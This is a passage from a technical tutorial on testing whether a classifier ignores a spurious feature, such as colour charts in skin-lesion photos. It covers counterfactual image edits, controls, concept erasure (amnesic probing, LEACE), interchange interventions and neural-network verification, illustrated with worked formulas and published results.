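An image generator can change features that are difficult to cut and paste, such as a pacemaker with its wires. Weng and colleagues use a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise step by step. A separate classifier for the shortcut guides each step, and an automatic mask limits the changes to a small region. Their method took about 46 minutes to alter 1,000 photographs of faces, compared with about 12 hours for the earlier method it builds on.

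The generator may have learned that pacemakers and heart disease go together. It could then remove signs of disease along with the pacemaker, and a classifier that correctly responds to those signs would appear to use the pacemaker. To reduce this risk, Weng and colleagues trained the steering classifier for the medical images only on diseased patients. They acknowledge that some generated images still differ in more than the intended feature.

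#### Word swaps

In a text comment, a developer can replace the name of one religious group with another and compare the abuse scores of the two versions. The new version may not make sense if it still mentions a mosque or a particular holiday, and a change in the score could then be due to the odd combination. If the score stays the same, those words may have given the classifier the same information as the original name. Changing them too makes the comment more coherent, but the test then covers more features than the name.

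### Positive and negative controls

Because of these side effects, the developer should run the same test on two other models. The positive control is a model known to use the feature, and it must fail the test. If it passes, the test is too weak to show that the penalised model ignores the feature. The negative control is a model that never saw the feature, and it must pass. If it fails, the side effects of the edits are probably changing its output.

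A developer can train a positive control on images with the feature added to one class, and a negative control on images without the feature. Both should have the same architecture as the model under test. Weng and colleagues' three training sets provide a graded version of these controls, although the balanced set still contains pacemakers. The classifier trained on that set could respond to a pacemaker in combination with other features, so its mean absolute change of 0.12 may not be due only to the editing.

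Nauta and colleagues' second classifier, trained on images with the charts painted over, is a negative control. It passed the removal test, newly misclassifying only 0.6% of benign images, but failed the insertion test, where 33.5% of its decisions flipped. The large changes disappeared when Nauta and colleagues filled the same regions with skin instead of a chart, so the charts themselves caused the flips. The researchers suggest that the charts were too unlike the training data for reliable predictions.

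If inserting charts flips a third of a penalised classifier's decisions, the flips alone do not prove that it learned to associate charts with benign lesions, because a classifier trained on images with the charts painted over does no better. The penalised classifier still fails the test of invariance, and a clinic would get wrong diagnoses whatever caused the flips.

### Planted artefacts and attribution methods

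Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, built both kinds of control to test explanation methods. They used hand X-rays labelled by bone age, knee X-rays and photographs of dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background to the training images of a single class, such as the hands of children before puberty.

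Each model received a spurious score, which is the share of images that the model assigns to an artefact's class after the artefact is added. The score uses only images that originally lacked the artefact and that the model did not already assign to that class. Models that scored above 0.85 counted as relying on the artefact. Models that scored below 0.1 for every class and all three artefacts counted as normal. A model that counted as normal may still change some decisions when an artefact is added, and it may rely on artefacts that nobody tested.

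Adebayo and colleagues then compared attribution maps with an ideal map that marks only the artefact. They measured similarity with the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for two random ones. The table gives the results for tagged images. SmoothGrad averages input gradients over noisy copies of an image, and guided backpropagation is a modified gradient that keeps only positive signals.

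| Task | Model | Input gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age | Relies on tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Bone age | Normal | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Knee | Relies on tag | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Knee | Normal | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Dog breeds | Relies on tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dog breeds | Normal | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

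The maps highlighted the tag in models that relied on it, but also in normal models. For dog breeds, the input gradients of the normal model resembled the ideal map more closely than those of the model that relied on the tag. A non-zero gradient on the tag means that the output responds to it at least slightly, so the maps of normal models are wrong only if they are read as showing that the tag changes the predicted class. The spurious score separates the two kinds of model far more clearly, partly because Adebayo and colleagues used it to select them.

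The attribution methods made the opposite error with background blur. The models relied on the blur, but none of the methods reliably showed it. This is closer to a suppressed attribution, although no penalty was involved. A blurred background has no object for an attribution map to outline, but an intervention can add or remove blur as easily as a tag.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For a classifier that relied on an artefact, the median rating was 4 among people who saw only its predictions and 3 among those who saw SmoothGrad maps, whether or not they had been warned about possible artefacts. Only people who received both a warning and scores from TCAV, the concept-based method described earlier, clearly rejected the classifier, with a median rating of 2.

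### Changing the feature and its proxies together

Changing only the marked input cannot show whether a model gets the same information from another input, as in the copied-input example. A developer who suspects that a warm lamp is a proxy for the chart can prepare four versions of each image: one with neither cue, one with only the chart, one with only the warm tint, and one with both.

Testing all four combinations of two cues matters even if the classifier uses both. Suppose it labels a lesion benign whenever it detects a chart or a warm tint. If an image has both, removing either one leaves the label unchanged, so two separate removal tests would detect neither cue. Removing both flips the label, and so does adding either one to an image that has neither. Eight suspected cues have 256 combinations, but recording changes in the logit, which revealed all eight shortcuts in Alavi's 2026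 experiment, can make testing most of them unnecessary.

A joint change is harder to interpret than a change to the chart alone, because changing the photograph's tint or scale also changes the lesion's colour or apparent size, either of which may be medically relevant. To judge how large a change in output is reasonable, the developer can test the same changes on a classifier trained on data in which tint and scale are unrelated to both charts and diagnoses.

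### Searching for the worst value

Random changes may miss the settings that affect the output most, such as one chart colour or a narrow range of brightness. Heo and colleagues search for such settings during training with projected gradient descent. This method changes the marked pixels step by step in the direction that most increases the label loss, while keeping each pixel within a fixed distance of its original value. They used seven steps and saw little benefit from more. The search is not guaranteed to find the worst change.

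This search can miss a penalised model's dependence on a feature because it follows the gradient that the penalty has suppressed. In the two-ReLU example, a search that starts at either training value of $x_2$ never moves, whereas one that starts at $x_2 = 0.5$ finds the dependence. Developers should therefore start from several random settings within the stated range, or evaluate a list of settings without using gradients. For a chart, the list could combine colours, sizes, positions and brightness levels.

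An unrestricted search can also produce false alarms. A search that can change every pixel of the patch independently can find noise that flips almost any image classifier's decision, even if the classifier was trained without any charts. Restricting the search to charts that a camera could photograph avoids much of this problem. The negative control should go through the same search, because the largest of many changes in a model's output is usually well above the average even when the model has learned no shortcut.

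### What does a test without flips establish?

Suppose that the model flips in a share $q$ of all cases in the population. The probability of seeing no flips in 300 independent cases is $(1-q)^{300}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099 .$$

If a test of 300 cases produces no flips, the flip rate $q$ is at most about 1% with 95% confidence, because a higher rate would produce no flips less than 5% of the time. For $n$ cases with no flips, the bound is roughly $3/n$, so a bound of 0.1% requires about 3,000 cases. A single flip among the 300 cases raises the bound to about 1.6%.

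The cases have to be independent. Thirty lesions with ten chart positions each give 300 pairs, but only 30 independent cases. If no lesion flips at any position, the upper bound on the share of lesions that flip at at least one of the ten positions is 9.5%.

The bound on the flip rate holds only for the population and intervention tested. A sample of benign lesions gives no bound for malignant ones, and a test with green charts gives none for red charts. Even within the tested range, a colour that appears in one chart out of a thousand could flip the decision every time it appears without raising the overall rate much. The bound also does not limit the largest change in probability. Guaranteeing a bound for every value in the range requires computing limits on the output instead of sampling it.

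### Relative core sensitivity

A model may resist changes to the marked region simply because it resists changes everywhere. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, compare the two with a measure called relative core sensitivity. They use masks that separate the core of an image, meaning parts of the object itself, from the rest. Core accuracy is the accuracy after adding random noise outside the core, and spurious accuracy is the accuracy after adding it to the core. With $a_C$ and $a_S$ for these accuracies and $\bar a$ for their average,

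$$\mathrm{RCS} = \frac{a_C - a_S}{2\min(\bar a,\, 1 - \bar a)} .$$

The denominator is the largest possible gap between two accuracies with that average, since neither can exceed 100% or fall below 0%. A model with accuracies of 95% and 85% has a gap of 10 points out of a possible 20, so its score is 0.5. A model with accuracies of 55% and 45% also has a gap of 10 points, but the largest possible gap is 100, so its score is 0.1.

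Among 42 pre-trained ImageNet models, convolutional networks averaged 0.41 and transformers 0.23. Ordinary accuracy predicted core accuracy poorly. Two networks whose ordinary accuracy differed by 0.37 points differed by 9.23 points in core accuracy.

The measure is useful for penalised models because it can show when a penalty mainly smooths the whole network. Singla and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks with a penalty on the loss gradient outside the core. The score was 0.624 without the penalty and 0.633 with it, well within the variation between their four runs. Adding noise outside the core during training gave 0.692, and combining the noise with the penalty gave 0.759. Heo and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 on six ImageNet classes and reported the score multiplied by 100. Their gradient penalty raised it from 47.9 to 52.5 but lowered average accuracy from 96.4% to 88.3%. Training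 on the worst changes their search found gave 58.7, and adding the penalty to that training gave 65.0, with an average accuracy of 94.6%.

Even a perfect score does not establish invariance. If a model is 90% accurate on clean images, 60% with noise outside the core and 0% with noise on the core, its score is 1, even though noise outside the core lowers its accuracy by 30 points. The noise may also be too weak to hide a large coloured chart. Because Singla and colleagues used Gaussian noise outside the core in both training and testing, some of their improvement may come from training on that type of noise.

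## How do interventions on hidden layers test whether a feature is used?

A probe can find the chart in a lesion classifier's hidden layers without showing that the output depends on it. To test for dependence, a developer can change the activations that carry the feature, let the rest of the network run as usual, and record how much the output changes. This helps when developers can't cleanly change the feature in the input, as with a photograph's tint. If the network combines the patch and the tint of a warm lamp into one internal signal for "chart", changing that signal tests both routes at once.

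The developer can erase the feature from the activations or perform an interchange intervention, which replaces the feature with its value from another example.

### Erasing a feature with repeated projections

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, introduced an erasure test and applied it to BERT, a language model that predicts words:

1. Train a linear probe for a property, such as part of speech, on the activations of one layer.
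2. Remove the direction or directions that the probe uses, train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until no probe does better than always guessing the most common value.
3. Pass the altered activations through the rest of the network, without retraining it, and measure the loss of accuracy on the network's own task.
4. Remove the same number of random directions from the original activations and compare the two losses.

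The second step is iterative nullspace projection, a method from *Null It Out* (2020). For a probe with a single weight vector $w$, one projection replaces the activations $h$ with

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\|w\|^2}\, w .$$

Now $w \cdot h' = 0$, so this probe gives every example the same score. A new probe can often still recover the property, because several directions may each carry part of it.

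Elazar and colleagues erased six grammatical properties from BERT's last layer. The input included the words to be predicted, so BERT's accuracy before the erasure was about 94%.

| Property erased | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (%) | Most common value (%) | Word accuracy after erasure (%) | Word accuracy after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 738 | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
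| Part of speech, 45 types | 585 | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 264 | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The reported rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance for the task is only 0.085, with a p-value of 0.871. But six properties are too few to rule out a relationship, and raw probe accuracy is a poor measure when the share of cases with the most common value ranges from 11% to 86%. Subtracting that share from probe accuracy gives a rank correlation of 0.77 with the loss of word accuracy. Ranking the properties by this loss also gives exactly the same order as ranking them by the number of directions removed, so part of the loss may come from the amount of erasure.

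Phrase boundaries are better evidence that a decodable property can be unimportant. A probe finds the start of a phrase far more often than chance, yet erasing that information does not lower the accuracy of BERT's word predictions. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use the information in an earlier layer.

### Erasing as little as possible

Removing 738 directions from a vector of 768 numbers leaves little of anything. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, derive the smallest change that hides a feature from every linear classifier. They prove that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess exactly when the average activation is the same for every value of the feature. This is equivalent to zero covariance between the activations and the feature. For activations $x$ and feature $z$, their eraser is

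$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,\bigl(x - \mathbb{E}[x]\bigr), \qquad W = \bigl(\Sigma_{xx}^{1/2}\bigr)^{+},$$

where $\Sigma_{xx}$ is the covariance matrix of the activations and $^{+}$ marks a pseudoinverse, which is the ordinary inverse where one exists. The calculation subtracts the average activation and multiplies by $W$, which makes all directions uncorrelated and equally variable. The matrix $P$ then picks out the directions that covary with $z$, formally the column space of $W\Sigma_{xz}$. Multiplying by $W^{+}$ returns this part to the original scale, and the eraser subtracts it from $x$.

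To erase information about 18 parts of speech from BERT, Belrose and colleagues had to remove 17 dimensions with LEACE and 360 with nullspace projection. The choice of method also changed the conclusion about where BERT uses part of speech, since nullspace projection had its greatest effect at layer 6 and LEACE had its greatest effect at layer 11.

In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of the original tests with both erasers. The original word accuracy was again 94.1%.

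| Property erased | Nullspace projection (%) | Random control (%) | LEACE (%) | Random control (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 8.7 | 4.7 | 86.8 | 93.7 |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 14.6 | 4.9 | 71.0 | 94.0 |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 73.0 | 90.2 | 90.2 | 94.0 |

With nullspace projection, removing random directions did more damage than erasing the property in two of the three cases, so the damage in those cases is not evidence that BERT uses the property. With LEACE, all three properties passed the control, but the estimated effect of grammatical role fell from 85 points to 7. All three also passed with mean projection, which removes the directions between class averages. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one such projection hides gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of nullspace projection, while disturbing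 other information less.

### A false alarm from correlated features

Even the smallest possible erasure can change the output of a network that never used the feature. Let the hidden state be $(c, s)$, where $c$ measures how benign the lesion looks and $s$ is the strength of the chart signal. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is 0.8, and the network outputs $c$. The covariance of the hidden state with $s$ is $(0.8, 1)$, and the LEACE formula gives

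$$r(c, s) = (c, s) - s\,(0.8,\, 1) = (c - 0.8s,\; 0).$$

The output is now $c - 0.8s$. Its variance is

$$1 - 2(0.8)(0.8) + 0.8^2 = 0.36,$$

so the erasure has removed 64% of the variance of an output that did not depend on $s$. If $c$ and $s$ are normally distributed and the classifier labels a lesion benign when its output is positive, 30% of the decisions flip. Changing $s$ alone in the original network would flip none.

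LEACE has to change $c$ to hide $s$ from all linear classifiers. If it deleted only the second number, $c$ would remain, and a linear model can predict 64% of the variance of $s$ from $c$. When $c$ and $s$ have correlation $\rho$, the erasure leaves a fraction $1-\rho^2$ of the variance of $c$.

The usual controls do not detect this false positive. If the layer has 512 uncorrelated activations apart from this pair, erasing a random direction removes only about 0.2% of the variance of $c$, so erasing $s$ looks far more damaging. Elazar and colleagues also use a selectivity control, in which they supply the property's true value alongside the erased activations and retrain the output layer. If accuracy recovers, they conclude that removing the property is enough to explain the lost accuracy. In the example it recovers completely, because the new layer can compute $(c - 0.8s) + 0.8s = c$. Elazar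 and colleagues acknowledge that a network may compensate in this way for the removal of unrelated properties.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove a related result for nullspace projection. A probe may give weight to features of the main task even when the concept's own features separate its values perfectly. This happens if the task features also predict the concept's value for the examples closest to the probe's boundary, since using them widens the gap between the concept's two values. Projecting out the probe's direction then mixes the concept with the task features or destroys them.

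Kumar and colleagues tested this on classifiers trained only on examples with one value of the concept. One classifier judged whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words. Repeated projection eventually reduced this classifier to random guessing whenever the concept and label were correlated in the data used to fit the eraser. Someone using amnesic probing would conclude that the classifier relied on negation. Training on a single value does not guarantee that a classifier ignores the concept, but in a synthetic text task Kumar and colleagues could also measure sensitivity to the concept by changing it in the input. When they stopped the projections as accuracy began to fall, the classifier was more sensitive to the concept than it had been before any projection.

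Erasure creates such a dependence in the $(c, s)$ example. Overall, $c - 0.8s$ is uncorrelated with $s$, but among lesions with the same $c$ it varies only with $s$. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a general result for a binary task label and a binary feature that are associated. If the activations retain any linear signal for the task, a linear classifier can detect the feature in the whole population or within at least one task label. In chest X-rays, where chest tubes are strongly associated with a collapsed lung, LEACE left the tubes detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

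A developer should therefore check how well the activations predict the legitimate feature before and after erasure. In the example, the share of the variance of $c$ that a linear model can predict falls from 100% to 36%, so lost task information may explain the change in output. A better test is to fit the eraser on images in which charts are unrelated to the lesion's appearance. The covariance with $s$ is then $(0, 1)$, and the eraser does not change $c$. For the ISIC data, the developer would first have to add charts to malignant images. He and colleagues instead fit one eraser to the differences within each diagnosis, which helps but can leave a correlation between the chart and how benign a lesion looks within that diagnosis.

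*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) modifies LEACE to also keep the covariance with the task label unchanged. In the example, with $c$ as the task variable, the output becomes $(c - 0.8s)/0.36$. Its covariance with $c$ is back to 1, but it has the same sign as after ordinary LEACE, so the same 30% of decisions flip.

### A false reassurance from nonlinear traces

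Linear erasure can also fail to remove a feature that the network uses. In the earlier network with hidden state $(c, a, as)$, the next layer recovers the chart signal $s$ and adds it to the output. If $c$ is unrelated to the chart, all three activations have zero covariance with $s$, so LEACE leaves them and the output unchanged. A developer would wrongly conclude that the network ignores the chart.

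Elazar and colleagues found signs that information in BERT can survive erasure. After they erased part-of-speech information from any one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers were only about 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. The later layers may have recovered the information from nonlinear traces, or from the special tokens that the erasure had skipped.

Belrose and colleagues try to prevent such recovery by erasing the feature at every layer, fitting each eraser to activations that the previous ones have altered. When they erased part of speech this way, the prediction error of LLaMA 7B, a language model, rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while random erasure left it at 0.69. Another linear eraser raised it to 3.24, so the size of the effect depends on the method. Each eraser removes only linear information. Belrose and colleagues doubt that anyone without detailed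 knowledge of how the data arose can hide a feature from all nonlinear classifiers without damaging the activations.

### Copying the feature from another example

Erasure can also produce a state that corresponds to no real input. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) points out that no English sentence has a subject noun that is neither singular nor plural. *LIBERTy* (2026) restricts LEACE to features that can be absent, such as a symptom, and excludes gender and occupation. A chart can be absent, but LEACE moves the chart signal to its average rather than to the value for "no chart". If half of the images contain a chart, the average is halfway between "chart" and "no chart", and the network may respond to it unusually.

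Interchange interventions instead replace part of the hidden state with a real value, taken from a run on another input. The method comes from *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger et al., 2021), which compares a network with a simpler causal model of the same task. The developer runs the network on a base image without a chart and a source image with one, copies the part of the hidden state that represents the chart from the source run into the base run, and lets the base run finish. If the network uses the chart, the output should change as it would if the base image had contained one; otherwise, it should stay the same.

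The feature may lie along a mixture of activations. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, write the general form as

$$\hat h = A^{-1}\bigl((I - D)\,A\,h_{\text{base}} + D\,A\,h_{\text{source}}\bigr).$$

The invertible matrix $A$ changes the basis of the activations so that the feature has its own coordinates, and $D$ is a diagonal matrix with ones at those coordinates and zeros elsewhere.

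In the correlated example, copying only $s$ correctly leaves the output $c$ unchanged. In the nonlinear example, copying both $a$ and $as$ gives the base image the source's value of $s$, and the output changes accordingly. Interchange avoids both errors if the developer copies the right coordinates, but a poor choice brings back the false alarm. Suppose that $s$ is $+1$ or $-1$ in the correlated example, and the developer copies the component along the difference between the average activations with and without a chart. This difference points along $(0.8, 1)$. Copying that component between two images with the same $c$ but opposite $s$ changes the output by 0.98.

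Distributed alignment search finds the coordinates by training $A$ so that swaps produce the outputs that the simpler causal model predicts. What the search can fit must be limited. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under reasonable assumptions, arbitrarily powerful nonlinear maps can match any neural network to any algorithm. Success with such a map would therefore not show whether the network uses the chart.

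### Did the intervention change the right thing?

Copying activations that do not carry the feature can leave the output unchanged even if the model uses the feature. Canby and colleagues therefore check interventions with separate probes, trained on data in which the properties are independent. They score each intervention from 0 to 1 on completeness, which is how fully it changes the target property, and on selectivity, which is how little it changes another property. The researchers tested BERT on choosing between singular and plural verbs.

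In the last layer, nullspace projection, which erases the property, had a completeness of 0.33 and a selectivity of 0.78. A method that uses the same kind of linear probe to push the activations to the opposite value had a completeness of 1.00 and a selectivity of 0.72. No method was reliable in every layer. Nonlinear replacements did best in layers 1 to 9, and the linear replacement did best in layers 10 to 12. The comparison may be somewhat biased against erasure, because the probes were not trained on erased activations and may produce arbitrary outputs for them.

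Copying activations from the chart's position can fail for another reason. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, take an image and a version without a certain visual cue, and replace the activations at the cue's position with those from the second version. They repeat this at each layer and measure

$$\frac{z(\text{original}) - z(\text{after replacement})}{z(\text{original}) - z(\text{cue removed from the image})},$$

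where $z$ is the logit of the originally predicted class. A value of 1 means that the replacement has the same effect as removing the cue from the image, and 0 means that it has none. They find that the cue's information first spreads to other positions while replacement still works, and that in later layers replacement largely stops working. A late-layer test that covers only the chart's position could therefore suggest that the network ignores a chart that it has already used. Replacing every activation in a layer of a network without connections that bypass it would avoid this, but the result would be the same as removing the chart from the image.

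Swapping can also create combinations of activations that no natural input produces. In a simple example from Grant and colleagues, the natural states of two activations fill a disc of radius $r$. Copying one coordinate between the points $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ can give $(r, r)$, which is 41% further from the centre than the edge of the disc. They found that three common types of intervention, including distributed alignment search, shift activations away from natural ones. Such a shift is harmless for a claim about the output if later layers do not respond to it, but it can mislead if it activates a normally inactive part of the network.

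For the lesion classifier, an unusual state may correspond to a malignant lesion beside a chart, so it does not necessarily mean the test is flawed. The developer can check whether the swapped state is realistic by comparing it with the activations from malignant images with pasted charts.

Researchers usually summarise such tests with interchange intervention accuracy, the share of tested pairs in which the output matches the simpler model's prediction. According to *PLOT* (2026), a high score supports the match on those pairs but does not prove that the match is exact. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) adds that the average does not show where the failures occur. Suppose the simpler model ignores charts, but the classifier follows the copied chart in every malignant base image and in no benign one. If 5% of the base images are malignant, the simpler model still scores 95%.

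## Can invariance be guaranteed rather than sampled?

Unlike an intervention test, a guarantee covers every value of the marked feature in a stated range. A developer can obtain one by keeping the feature out of the network, or by calculating limits on the output of a network that receives it.

### Deleting the input or fixing its value

If a developer deletes a column from a table before training, the model is invariant to that column over any range, because the column never enters the calculation. Fixing the column to a constant $c$ has the same effect, because the model then computes $F(c, x_{\text{rest}})$ whatever the actual value of the marked feature is.

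Fixing an input in a trained model can make it inaccurate. The earlier model $x_1 + 5(x_2 - x_1)^2$ labels a lesion benign when its output exceeds 0.5. With $x_2$ fixed at 0, it outputs 0 for a malignant-looking lesion and 6 for a benign-looking one, so both labels are right. With $x_2$ fixed at 1, the outputs are 5 and 1, so it labels every lesion benign. The model is invariant to $x_2$ in both cases. Fixing the value before training avoids the problem, since the network then has to learn to predict without the feature.

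Charts are harder to delete than columns because their position varies between photographs. If the developer paints a grey ellipse over each chart, the chart's colour can no longer affect the output, but the ellipse still shows that there was a chart. Cropping every photograph to a box around the lesion removes any chart outside the box. The guarantee covers a chart's presence only if the box's position doesn't depend on the chart either, which is hard to ensure if another neural network draws the box.

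Deleting $s$ from the inputs does not stop a model from using a proxy for it. In the copied-input example, a model trained without $s$ puts a weight of 1 on the copy $p$, just as the penalised model does.

### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation works on networks that still receive the marked feature. The developer sets a lowest and a highest value for each marked input, keeps the other inputs at their actual values, and calculates limits layer by layer. If a layer computes $Wz + b$ and each $z_i$ lies within $r_i$ of $\mu_i$, then the layer's outputs lie within $|W|r$ of $W\mu + b$, where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to both limits gives the new limits.

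The earlier two-ReLU example, $f = x_1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 0.25) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 0.75)$, shows how this works for $x_2$ between 0 and 1:

| Quantity | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| $x_2 - 0.25$ | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 0.25)$ | 0 | 0.75 |
| $x_2 - 0.75$ | −0.75 | 0.25 |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 0.75)$ | 0 | 0.25 |
| Difference of the two ReLUs | −0.25 | 0.75 |

The true contribution of $x_2$ lies between 0 and 0.5. The calculated interval is sound, because it contains every possible value, but it is twice as wide as necessary because the subtraction treats the two ReLUs as if they could vary separately. The lower limit combines 0 from the first ReLU, which requires $x_2 \le 0.25$, with 0.25 from the second, which requires $x_2 = 1$.

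With the earlier threshold of 0.6, no value of $x_2$ changes the label if $x_1$ is at most 0.1 or above 0.6. The intervals prove this only if $x_1$ is at most −0.15 or above 0.85, so a failed proof is not evidence that the model uses the feature. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ is always zero, but its interval is from −1 to 1.

### Why exact verification is hard

Splitting the range of $x_2$ at 0.25 and 0.75, where the ReLUs switch on, tightens the bounds. The function is linear within each piece, so the developer can keep it as a formula in $x_2$ instead of a pair of limits. The three formulas are $0$, $x_2 - 0.25$ and $0.5$, which together give the exact output range of 0 to 0.5.

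A large network has too many linear pieces to check one by one. Each ReLU that can be on or off within the range may double the number of pieces, so 30 such ReLUs can produce about a billion. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) cites a 2017 proof that problems of this kind are NP-complete even for fully connected networks. Every known algorithm for such problems can take exponentially long in the worst case.

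Most verifiers use branch and bound. They calculate bounds on the network's output that take little compute for the whole input range, split the range where the bounds are too loose, and repeat this on each part. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe one tool, PyRAT, that always reaches a definite answer for ReLU networks if it has enough time. The ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, have only five inputs and 300 neurons, but the original verification runs took between seconds and days, and some never finished.

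Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list the problems that verifiers faced in the latest contest:

| Networks | Parameters | Input values | Time limit per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds |
| ResNets for CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds |
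| VGG-16 for ImageNet photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 minutes on average |

These are the sizes of the problems posed, and the tools did not necessarily solve them all. The CIFAR-100 networks should also be easier to verify than ordinary ones, because their training used one of the bounding methods. The ISIC experiments used VGG-16, but some of the verification problems for that design change only a single pixel. In the transformer problems, every colour value can change, but only by 1/255 of its range, whereas a chart can change thousands of values by half their range.

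A developer can make the problem smaller by describing the chart with a few numbers, such as its colour and brightness, and having a fixed program draw it onto the image. The verifier then needs intervals for only those numbers instead of for 5,000 colour values, but the guarantee covers only the charts that the program can draw. One of the competition's benchmarks uses a similar arrangement, in which a generator of sheared digits feeds a digit classifier.

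Robustness problems in the competition are typically about whether one image keeps its label, a weaker property than invariance. Checking invariance for a whole range of lesions means comparing two runs of the same network, one with the chart and one without. According to Ladner and colleagues, the competition's standard format could not express properties that involve several runs of a network. A new version, released in 2026 to fix this and other problems, lets a specification declare several networks.

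Kaulen and colleagues report that NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, includes a method that handles large networks better but gives only probabilistic guarantees. A rare chart colour could still change the label under such a guarantee, as it could under the earlier bound from 300 cases without a flip.

### Training on perturbed inputs

Instead of verifying a network after ordinary training, Heo and colleagues train it to withstand changes to the marked features. For each example they minimise

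$$\ell\bigl(f(x), y\bigr) + \alpha \max_{\|\epsilon\|_\infty \le \kappa} \ell\bigl(f(x + \epsilon \odot m), y\bigr),$$

where $\ell$ is the label loss and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second term. The mask $m$ lets only the marked features move, each by at most $\kappa$.

They approximate the maximum in three ways. The first, which takes the least computation, averages the loss over copies with random noise in the marked region. The second is the gradient-based search described earlier, which can miss the worst change. The third uses interval bounds to calculate the loss from the lowest possible logit for the correct class and the highest possible logits for the others, so the result is never smaller than the true worst-case loss.

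Only the interval version gives a guarantee. If the bounded loss on an image is $\ell$, the probability of the correct class stays at or above $e^{-\ell}$ however the marked pixels vary within the range. With a bounded loss of 0.1, that probability stays above 0.9, so it can change by less than 0.1. Heo and colleagues recommend this version only for small networks, with fewer than four layers, because interval bounds scale poorly.

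The guarantee applies to one image and its mask. Since the ISIC masks cover charts in benign images only, this training never places a chart beside a malignant lesion, and the developer has to calculate separate bounds for images that contain both. The guarantee also covers only colour changes of up to $\kappa$. If colour values run from 0 to 1, a $\kappa$ of 0.1 covers a slightly faded chart but not its replacement by bare skin.

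#### Theorem 2 and the role of coverage

Heo and colleagues support this approach with a second theorem about the Gaussian process from their Theorem 1. They call an input covered if its loss is below a small threshold. The coverage $C$ is the largest distance, measured along $x_2$, from any input to the nearest covered one. Theorem 2 states that

$$|f(x + [0, \delta]^T) - f(x)| \le 2C\,\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\,\delta_{\max} f_{\max},$$

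where $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest change in $x_2$ and $f_{\max}$ is the largest value of the function. Here $\alpha/\beta$ is again the average of the inverse squared length scale. More effective training makes $C$ smaller, so the bound can shrink without extra smoothing.

The proof has a gap. It limits the slope at each input to a multiple of the function's value there, but a function can be steep where it crosses zero. It also ignores the small differences in output between covered inputs that a small loss still allows.

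A simpler argument supports the same idea. Suppose the output's slope in $x_2$ is at most $L$ in absolute value, and every value of $x_2$ lies within $C$ of one where the output is within $e$ of the label. The output is then within $LC + e$ of the label everywhere, so the outputs at any two values of $x_2$ differ by at most $2(LC + e)$. If $L = 1$, as in the two-ReLU example, and the values where the output is known to be within $e$ of the label are 0.1 apart, then $C$ is 0.05 and the bound is $0.1 + 2e$.

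Some limit on the slope is still necessary, but it can be looser when coverage is good. Good coverage is realistic for one feature, but not for a patch with 5,000 colour values, where even two settings per value give $2^{5000}$ combinations, far more than any training run can sample.

#### Proposition 1 and the size of the noise

The earlier linear example, in which random noise fails to suppress $D$ marked copies of the label, is Proposition 1 of Heo and colleagues. If the legitimate input's noise has variance $1/K$, then with $K = 10$ and $D = 100$ the copies together keep $100/110$, or about 91%, of the weight.

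This figure assumes that the noise added in training has a variance of 1. The proof makes this assumption "without loss of generality", but the result depends on it. The fitted weight on each input is proportional to one over its noise variance, so with added noise of variance $s^2$ the copies' share is

$$\frac{D}{D + K s^2}.$$

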